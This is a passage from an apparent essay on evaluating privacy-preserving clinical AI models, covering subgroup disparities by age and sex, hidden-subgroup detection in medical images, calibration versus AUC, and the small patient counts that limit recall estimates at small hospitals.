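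Results by age and sex within each hospital are rarer still. Rahman and colleagues compared cities but not groups within them, and Mohammadi and colleagues found almost no work on combined groups such as older women. Even these breakdowns can miss the patients who lose most. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used algorithms to search medical images for groups on which a model did badly, and found much larger gaps than those between recorded demographic groups. That work didn't concern noise, but a table by age and sex wouldn't identify the miners in the example either.

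Studies should also check whether estimated risks match real ones in each group, though this check isn't enough alone. In the 2026 X-ray study, the network that started from random weights had an AUC of only 0.52 at the strictest privacy budget, yet its average calibration error was the smallest of all five.

Small hospitals will struggle to measure how much accuracy they lose. Measuring recall to within ten percentage points takes about 100 patients with the disease, and hospital E in the tuberculosis example has 10. If the model found eight of them, its true recall there could be from about 44% to 97%.
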